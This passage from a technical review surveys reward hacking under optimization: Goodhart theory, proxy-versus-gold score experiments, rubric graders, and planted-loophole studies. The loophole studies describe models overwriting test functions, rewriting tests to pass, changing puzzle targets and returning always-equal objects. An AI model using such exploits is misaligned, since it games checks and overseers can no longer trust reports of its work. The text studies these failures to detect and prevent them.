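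Learned graders are especially vulnerable to Goodhart effects near the ceiling. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that optimizing against a learned reward shifts the distribution of outputs, so a grader's accuracy on its training data doesn't guarantee good behavior afterwards. If raters compared answers from earlier, weaker models, the grader has the least data about the kind of answer a saturated policy writes.

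### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The size of the grader's largest errors matters as well as their direction. A distribution has a light tail if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−t), and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than every exponential, as 1/t³ does. The normal distribution has a light tail. With heavy tails, a very large total usually comes from one extreme contribution rather than several moderate ones.

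Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects quality when reward is true quality plus error. They proved that if the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from that model. This result doesn't require quality and error to be independent.

One can build such a policy by raising the combined probability of all outputs whose reward exceeds t to 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. With a tail of 1/t³ and t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, at a KL distance of about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the probability needs to reach only 0.001%, and the distance is about 0.0003. With a tail of e^(−t), the same construction requires a KL distance of about 10 for both values of t, because the log of the tail probability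 falls in proportion to t.

A policy built this way behaves almost exactly like the starting model, apart from an occasional output with an enormous score. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a light one, average quality stays at the starting model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of improvement "catastrophic", even though the policy does no worse than the starting model.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. Because exp(λR) is the product of exp(λV) and exp(λE), independence makes the error factor cancel out of the average of V, so quality changes just as it would under a perfect grader. If quality does have a ceiling, the ideal policy therefore approaches it and stays there while error continues to add to the reward.

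Kwa and colleagues' result complements the earlier limit on how much the share of hacks can change at a given KL distance. A small KL distance limits how often a policy can hack, but not how much reward each hack gets. With pass/fail rewards, only the frequency matters because no hack can get more than 1. With an unbounded score, a policy that hacks once in 100,000 outputs could get most of its average reward from that one output.

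*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that a policy can move far from its starting point in directions where the grader is accurate, or move only slightly and concentrate on an exploit that was already nearby.

Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL distance will more likely both keep growing, in which case quality may improve too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL distance at a fixed target, where they expect quality to end up near the starting level. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem, but bounding a reward can create a new error. For example, an agent that trades stocks for clipped profits has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits.

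They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, although Starling's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored very highly. A policy that used the best one found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward while moving a KL distance of about 13. These results suggest that the models' errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

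Researchers have measured declines in quality under optimization, which would never happen if errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the declines probably occur because error and quality are not independent. A policy optimized for high error may start producing features that people dislike.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can cause trouble. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores unusually good and bad answers exactly, but adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to every answer within one unit of the average. To score 6, an average answer needs an error of three standard deviations, while an exceptional answer needs a quality six standard deviations above the mean. Nearly all scores that high therefore belong to middling answers, and stricter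 selection can't lift average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better middling answers need less help from error, which puts it at 1.)

### A geometric account

Karwowski and colleagues give a different explanation of the decline, which assumes nothing about the distribution of errors. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and average reward is a linear function of a point's coordinates. Each reward function therefore defines a direction, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much they disagree.

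Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, true reward also rises. Eventually the policy reaches a face, because it can't take an action less than 0% of the time. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy most, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the proxy and the true reward point in directions 40 degrees apart, and a face turns the path 60 degrees away from the proxy, on the side away from the true reward. The path is now 100 degrees from the true reward, so the true reward falls while the proxy still rises. If the face turned the path by only 30 degrees, the path would be 70 degrees from the true reward, and both would keep rising. Along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next,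 so the path bends further from the proxy's direction and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

True reward stays exactly flat only if the path runs at 90 degrees to it. This happens when the true reward doesn't depend on whatever is changing, such as the choice between bullet points and prose. Otherwise, an apparent plateau in this picture is a stretch where performance is still rising slowly or has already begun to fall.

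The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The ratio to check before each step is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved, divided by the steepest gain possible in any direction. Training should stop at the first step where this ratio is below sin θ, because beyond that point some true reward within the allowed angle would fall. If θ is 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.64, so training stops at the 60-degree turn, where the ratio is 0.5, but continues at the 30-degree turn, where it is 0.87.

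Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, randomly drawn one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as the true reward could fall in the worst case, even though most of the possible true rewards it allows for would have kept rising.

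The 19.3% depends on the choice of environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for language models. It does show that an imperfect proxy often causes no decline. Applying the rule to a language model would also require a bound on θ and an estimate of how often the model takes each possible action, both of which are hard to get.

### The shapes a curve can take

Khalaf and colleagues classify the ways true quality can change as selection on a proxy gets stronger. Increasing n in best-of-n selection favors outputs with higher proxy scores, so the curve of true quality against n is a smoothed version of the curve of true quality against proxy score.

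| How quality varies as the score rises | What stronger selection does to quality |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Raises it steadily |
| Rises, then falls among the highest scores | Raises it, then lowers it ("reward hacking") |
| Falls, then rises among the highest scores | Lowers it, then raises it ("reward grokking") |
| Falls throughout | Lowers it from the start |

The shape of the curve also depends on where selection starts, even with the same grader. Suppose quality peaks at a certain score. As selection gets stronger, a weak model that usually scores below the peak will improve before it declines, but a saturated model already scores near the peak, so it gets worse almost immediately.

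Khalaf and colleagues claim that for any bounded true reward, the curve has at most one turning point. This holds if quality changes direction only once as the score rises, but it looks too strong in general. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs below the 90th percentile of score, 0 from there to the 99.9th, 1 again up to the 99.999th, and 0 above that. The average quality of the selected output is then 0.90 for n = 1, 0.14 for n = 20, 0.94 for n = 5,000 and almost 0 for n = 1,000,000. So average quality can recover after a decline and then decline again as n grows.

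They also provide an algorithm that finds the turning point, assuming there is only one. For the softer selection rule, it looks for the setting at which the score's percentile and true quality have zero covariance among the selected outputs. This criterion is close to the earlier condition for quality to stop rising. The algorithm needs a sample of outputs with trusted quality scores. The analysis covers selection among a fixed model's outputs and extends to the ideal KL-penalized policy, but an actual training run may follow a different path.

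A grader with a constant error, which changes no ranking, always belongs in the first row of the table. Its var(E) is zero, so the formula gives a real-quality share of 100%. The angle in Karwowski and colleagues' geometry is also zero, which they prove is equivalent to ranking all policies identically.

The constant must apply to the whole output, though. If the grader adds it to every step of a task whose length the model controls, a positive constant rewards longer attempts and a negative constant rewards shorter ones. The forum post on Goodhart's law describes an agent that was learning to cross a room where penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach. It learned to walk out of bounds, which ended the episode with a score of zero.

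### Which effect the saturation argument needs

The regressional effect alone can raise reward without any improvement in quality. This requires that quality vary little among the policy's outputs and that the grader consistently prefer some of them for reasons unrelated to quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports such a case in a production system. A revised prompt raised a model judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The revision changed a prompt rather than a model's weights, but the same preference in a training reward would push a policy toward the same vocabulary.

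Performance declines only if the grader overrates worse outputs, which usually requires the extremal effect. Heavy-tailed errors are an exception, because they can return performance to its starting level even when they are independent of quality. Once performance has saturated, a weaker correlation between grader error and low quality is enough to cause a decline. Whether that correlation exists depends on how the grader scores outputs that the policy may not have produced yet, and a flat performance curve gives no information about those scores.

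## Experiments that check the training score against a more trusted one

As training produces new outputs, experimenters need a second score to check how the grader handles them. They usually train a policy on one score, the proxy score, and at regular checkpoints also grade its outputs with a more trusted score, the gold score, which they never use in training. If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving, but if only the proxy score rises, the extra reward comes from outputs on which the two graders disagree.

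The gold score can't be used in training, because any score that shapes the policy becomes a target itself. Computing the gold score for every output also usually takes too many resources.

### The first fitted curves

Measuring how quality changes under optimization takes so many preference labels that collecting them from people would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 labels recording which of two answers the gold model scored higher. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept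 rising.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. With the starting policy's average score set to zero, two formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold score of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at d = 2 and returns to the starting policy's quality at d = 4. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times that distance. It returns to the starting policy's quality at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

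Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory implied them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The other formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Both curves are nearly flat around their peaks. When d is 30% past the peak, the best-of-n curve is 9% below its maximum and the reinforcement learning curve only 4%, while a proxy score that grows in proportion to d has risen by 30%. In a noisy evaluation, this decline would probably look like a plateau.

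Gao and colleagues interpret the results using Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart with normal, independent errors can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall, and most of the β term, to extremal Goodhart. They attribute the difference between the proxy score's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and they expect causal Goodhart to look much like it in these data. They don't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which is consistent with the extremal explanation, but the researchers did not directly measure how far outputs had moved from the proxy's training data.

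In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score at any given KL distance as policies trained without one, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also compared two policy sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This fits poorly with a simple version of the saturation argument, under which the larger policy might be expected to exploit the grader's errors sooner because it had less real improvement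 left to make.

### Rubric graders near their maximum score

More recent experiments use language models to grade answers against a rubric, and the experimenters don't plant a loophole. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric of about 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, judged the answers during training, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as satisfied.

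Every 20 steps, the policy also answered 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded these answers. The stronger model cost about twenty times as much to run.

The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same benchmark answers kept rising, to 72%. Over the same late steps, the reward on the training questions averaged 98.0%, close to its maximum. The difference between 98% and 72% reflects new questions and rubrics, while the difference between 72% and the gold score reflects only the choice of judge.

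In a second run, on science questions, the gold score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% by step 600. Late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

Uniform strictness in the gold judge can't explain these curves, but a bias against the style of the policy's later answers could. On the final medical answers, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. If Claude, the stronger judge, is right, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted criteria far more often than it wrongly rejected them.

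Yang and colleagues then tried leaving out a random part of each rubric when computing the reward. At every step they chose again which criteria to omit, and they omitted the same ones for all answers to a question so the answers remained comparable. A stock layout that satisfies "well organized" earns credit only on steps where that criterion is included.

| | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
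|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: peak gold score | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Medical: gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical: training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Science: peak gold score | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Science: gold score, steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science: training reward, steps 400–600 | 94.8% | 96.3% | 95.7% |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks, but it made the later decline smaller. The science run with half the criteria dropped still lost 16.4 points from its peak. On the medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late gold score than dropping none. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together worked somewhat better than dropping them one at a time, because any copy left in keeps rewarding the same behavior.

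The larger model's two-point gain on the medical questions could be chance. Nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped individually. Its late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, a difference of 3.1 points, against 23.2% without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be chance.

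### How much of the new reward is false

A gap between two scores combines errors the grader made from the start with errors the policy has only just learned to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by looking only at new credit. At each checkpoint, a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the criteria that the training grader now marked as satisfied but had not marked 25 steps earlier. A credit counted as false only if all three models rejected it. For example, if the grader newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 13, 65% of the new credit is false.

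They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, with a weak grader and with a strong one. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria when grading the untrained model's answers. The strong grader, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

| Share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Weak grader | Strong grader |
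|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and leveled off. With the strong grader, the two scores stayed close.

The rising share of false credits fits the saturation argument but is easy to overinterpret. As real improvements run out, the policy earns fewer genuine new credits, so the false share rises even if the number of false credits stays constant. The measure also counts a criterion as new each time the policy regains credit it had lost.

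Exploitation seems to begin before the plateau. At the first checkpoint, when much of the real improvement was still to come, 39% of the new medical credit and 63% of the new science credit was already false, meaning that it came from grading errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical experiment with the weak grader and a 32-billion-parameter policy. This policy got better at the task, and its panel score was highest at the final checkpoint, but the false share of its new credit also rose by about 25 percentage points over the run, from a similar starting value.

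The mix of false credits stayed about the same throughout training and for both graders, although the weak grader gave about seven times as many. Of the 53,447 false credits in the four main runs, 36.0% went to answers that met only part of a compound requirement, 34.6% to content the answer implied but never stated, and 29.4% to answers that matched the topic or a related concept instead of the exact claim. The stable mix is mild evidence against a change in regime, in which late training would expose new kinds of failure. The policy seems mostly to have found more of the errors the grader was already making. The three categories are broad, however, and could hide a change of style like the one in Yang and colleagues' science run.

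Since the panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared the probability the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Under the weak grader, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that no alarm computed from the training record can work in every possible case. The signal probably works because the model can already recognize fairly well what a good answer to the rubric looks like.

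### When the two scores move in opposite directions

Creative writing has no list of facts to check, so a judge usually compares two stories and picks the better one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies this way. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a proxy judge picked one, and the update made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The proxy judges were trained on the choices of a larger gold judge, a model with 32 billion parameters that had been trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

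The policies received Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Each judge has its own scale, so a proxy rating of 1,800 can't be compared with a gold rating of 800, but changes within either scale are meaningful.

In one run, both the policy and the proxy judge had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These ratings imply that the proxy judge would pick the later policy's story over the earlier one's about 72% of the time, and the gold judge only about 15% of the time. The gold rating was noisy, but even the 577 recorded ten steps before the end was far below the peak. Raychev and colleagues describe this as divergence from a learned reference and don't claim that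 human readers would have seen a decline.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of how well it trained a policy. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the direct judge reached a higher peak gold score. Those scores also fell less after the peak, by an average of 60 points for policies trained by direct judges and 130 for policies trained by reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

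### A gold peak is not a solved task

A gold curve can peak while the policy still has much to learn besides the grader's errors. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2%, with more than two thirds of the gold score still unearned. Models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters peaked lower, at 27.9% and 19.8%, on the same questions and with the same judges. Better answers than the smaller models' clearly existed, since the 8-billion-parameter model was writing them.

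Changing only the grader can also move the peak, so the peak isn't a fixed limit of the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their two medical policies on HealthBench, the larger benchmark from which HealthBench-Hard comes. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The same starting model, trained with the strong grader, reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that level. In the story experiment, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached a gold rating of 961 with a direct judge, against 803 with the reasoning judge of the same size. Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies gave higher gold peaks for the same policy. The policies trained with the poorer graders could have learned to produce better answers, but they stopped improving because the reward no longer led toward those answers.

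Showing the model the rubric gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement was left. With the rubric in the prompt, the panel gave the untrained Qwen2.5-7B 0.75 on the medical questions and 0.65 on the science questions. No checkpoint trained with the weak grader did as well without the rubric. The model was therefore capable of writing better answers than those checkpoints did, but the rubric helps a great deal, and the model may not have been able to write such answers without it.

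A peak can also reflect how little the grader has been taught. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gold score that a given number of preference comparisons can support. Their model assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and gives no information about any others. The best anyone can do is pick the best response among those compared, and the best of 2M normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Separately, a policy within a KL distance K of the starting model can gain at most σ√(2K). Leaving aside a factor for how many of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, the gain therefore grows roughly as

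√min(K, log M).

This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, because once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain no more information for the policy to use. Doubling the data allows a KL distance about 0.7 larger, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling n.

To test the data part of the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to determine the exact formula, though √log M fit better for the larger proxies. With noisy labels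 the fit was looser, at about 95% to 96%. They selected or reweighted a fixed model's responses and did not train a policy. The formula limits the gain but doesn't imply that quality must fall once the limit is reached.

If missing information causes the peak, new labels for the policy's current outputs could make real performance improve again. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a developer splits a run of total distance d into k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one, the final gold score is higher by βd log k, provided α and β stay the same throughout. Gao and colleagues derived this from the curve but did not run the experiment.

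### How far to trust the gold score

Every gold score in these experiments comes from a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that treating the gold model as ground truth ignores any difference between its labels and what people want.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The panel's models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader did about as well, scoring 80.2 on medicine and 80.1 on science, while the weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5. So when the panel rejects a credit that the strong grader gave, it is unclear which of them an expert would agree with. There is stronger evidence that the weak grader is less accurate than the panel, but these tests used answers from older GPT-4 models instead of the trained policies.

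A panel can also apply a rubric correctly and still miss a decline. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel's models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of questions. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized false or irrelevant material. When judging without a rubric, the models were instructed to mark down long lists containing errors, which may have favored the shorter answers. Even so, quality may well have fallen while the proxy and gold scores rose together, and a developer comparing those scores would have seen no plateau.

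The gold judge for stories probably has weaknesses too. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct-judge policy at its gold peak began with the same line, a pattern that a judge can't detect when it sees only two stories at a time. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best policies from the two kinds of judge, it chose the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to confirm the gold judge's ranking. Because the proxies learned from the gold judge's choices, they may share some of its errors. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so the gold curve would peak later than real quality does.

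Most of the trained policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect of policy size varied across experiments. Gao and colleagues found that size barely affected where the gold score peaked. Under Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, perhaps because the larger policy found the judge's weaknesses sooner. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak grader, the 32-billion-parameter policy was still improving at step 400, whereas the 7-billion-parameter policy had peaked at step 250.

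## Whether exploitation waits until honest gains run out

Mahmoud and colleagues found false credit from their first checkpoint onward. But nobody had identified their graders' errors in advance, so the researchers couldn't tell when the policy first had a chance to exploit each one. Other experimenters plant a loophole themselves, so they know what the exploit looks like, can count how often the policy uses it, and can check separately whether the policy does the intended task.

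These experiments can test two explanations of exploitation. If the policy exploits the reward because it has little room left to earn more by doing the task better, exploitation should start only after the honest score levels off. If it does so because the tasks are difficult, exploitation should be worst on tasks it usually fails, and may start as soon as training does.

### A bonus for an irrelevant word

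The simplest test is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by the AI company Prime Intellect. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, to write short texts that follow explicit rules. One prompt asked for a text about exercise in exactly five lowercase sentences with no commas, and set six other rules. A program checked the rules and computed a visible score. The model also got a hidden bonus for including the word "silver", which no prompt mentioned. The total reward was a weighted average of the visible score and the bonus, so even a text that followed every rule could still gain reward by including "silver".

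Prime Intellect then changed how easy the visible score was to earn, and kept the hidden bonus the same:

| What earned the visible score | Visible score during training | Step at which half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Following every rule at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Following the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
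| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The results partly support both explanations. "Silver" spread fastest when the rules were out of reach, somewhat slower when the policy had mastered the task from the start, and slowest when the visible score could still improve. Room for honest improvement only delayed the exploit, since even in the last two rows, half the texts contained the word before the 100-step run ended.

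Adding a rule against the letter "v", which every text containing "silver" breaks, made the exploit spread more. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the visible score became harder to raise.

Prime Intellect explains the pattern as competition for a limited training signal. Whether the two rewards compete depends on the algorithm. Suppose the word "silver" adds 0.2 to the reward and one text in a group of eight contains it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if the eight visible scores are equal, that text gets an advantage of 2.65. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, the word contributes only about 1.0. Without the division, the word contributes the same amount in both cases because the two rewards add. Even then, Adam's rescaling could produce some competition.

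The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since each row gives a single figure. Other changes moved the timing just as much. A system prompt telling the model not to write about metals moved the takeoff of "silver" from step 64 to step 41. The exploit's starting frequency mattered even more. In a separate set of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. "Midnight", which appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start, reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps, and "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% at step 100.

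### Loopholes that replace a correct answer

In programming tasks, a hack usually earns the same reward as a correct program instead of adding to that reward. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that defining a function with that name in its own program would replace the real tests.

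Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every run with the loophole and no countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct programs after about 80 to 100 steps. After the full 200 steps, 79% of its answers to evaluation problems were hacks, and another 14% were correct programs that replaced the tests anyway. In some runs, the correct programs then became rarer and plain hacks took their place.

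If a program has a 30% chance of passing the real tests, replacing them raises its expected reward from 0.3 to 1. If its chance is 99%, the gain is only 0.01. This loophole therefore raises reward most on the problems the policy is most likely to fail, as the difficulty explanation predicts.

The delay fits Moya and colleagues' simplest case, where hacks increase relative to correct answers only if they are already more common. Hacks started at a rate of 0.09%, so they would have been more common only on problems the model solved less than once in a thousand attempts. Hacking probably began on those problems and then spread to the rest, because all the problems train the same parameters.

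Wong and colleagues also compared ways to stop the hacking, with three runs of each:

- With perfect labels, a penalty for each hack kept the hacking rate near 0%. Leaving hacks out of the updates held it to 0.9%. Both methods produced better programmers than training without the loophole did, which surprised the experimenters.
- When they flipped 10% of the labels at random, the penalty left an average hacking rate of 15%, and one of the three runs learned the hack.
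- A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, but a penalty based on it kept hacking at 0%. The kind of mistake a detector makes seems to matter as well as the number.
- Asking for hacks during training and dropping the request afterwards, a method called inoculation prompting, gave modest and unreliable protection.

In the 0.9% case, no hack contributed to the updates, yet attempts to replace the tests kept growing. Correct programs that also replaced the tests still earned their reward, so training could still reinforce this behavior.

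Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, used nearly the same loophole with two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Both tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their own programs failed the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly attempted honest solutions. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and hacking became their main strategy. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

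To find out what brought the hacking back, Wu and Tang first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly for the whole run, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking. They then tested the effect of scarce honest reward more directly by limiting how many correct programs could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking returned sooner in both models.

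The limit left the problems and the loophole unchanged, so the problems' nominal difficulty can't explain the effect. The test is imperfect, though, because the problems also stay hard for longer for a policy that learns less from its correct programs. The runs do show that hacking can start before the model has learned to solve the task. After training on the harder problems, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems when it could change the tests, and solved only 1.2% when it couldn't.

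### What a flat true score can hide

Exploitation sometimes begins just as the true score levels off. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task from the number game Countdown, where the player might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. The model received one file for its expression and another with the test, and it returned both. It could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate check that never affected training recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

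Only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. In both, cheating rose sharply as the true score leveled off. The other six got better at the puzzles even though they had the same opportunity to cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 passing solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats, which o4-mini had produced on its own when it couldn't find an answer. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Their true scores fell as the cheating began. When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not cheat, and its true score reached about 0.78.

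Llama-3.1-8B did not start cheating after the same fine-tuning, so tiny amounts of contamination did not affect every model. In a further test on three smaller models, every version of the data had 2,000 examples, and cheating began earlier when 10% or 20% of them were cheats than when 5% were. As with "Tuesday" and "midnight", an exploit that is more common at the start spreads sooner.

The plateaus in the first two models are weaker evidence for the headroom explanation than they look, because every cheat replaces an honest attempt. Suppose the success rate of a policy's honest attempts rises from 50% to 60% while the share of attempts that cheat rises from 0% to 17%. Only 83% of attempts are now honest, so the true score is 0.83 × 60%, or still about 50%, even though the policy has improved at the task. An experimenter can measure honest skill separately by testing each checkpoint with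 the loophole closed.

The best evidence that exploitation follows a peak in real performance comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition programming problems, using an incomplete test suite with three loopholes, one of which let through an object that compares equal to everything. At each checkpoint, they also showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what flaw in the grader might explain this. Two other models rated its replies.

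The model could judge correctness by about step 27 and predict the grader's verdict by about step 47. Its pass rate on a complete test suite peaked at 49% near step 100. The model could explain how to exploit the grader at about step 103, but hacks didn't make up a quarter of its programs until about step 164. By the end, it passed 86% of the incomplete tests and 12% of the complete ones.

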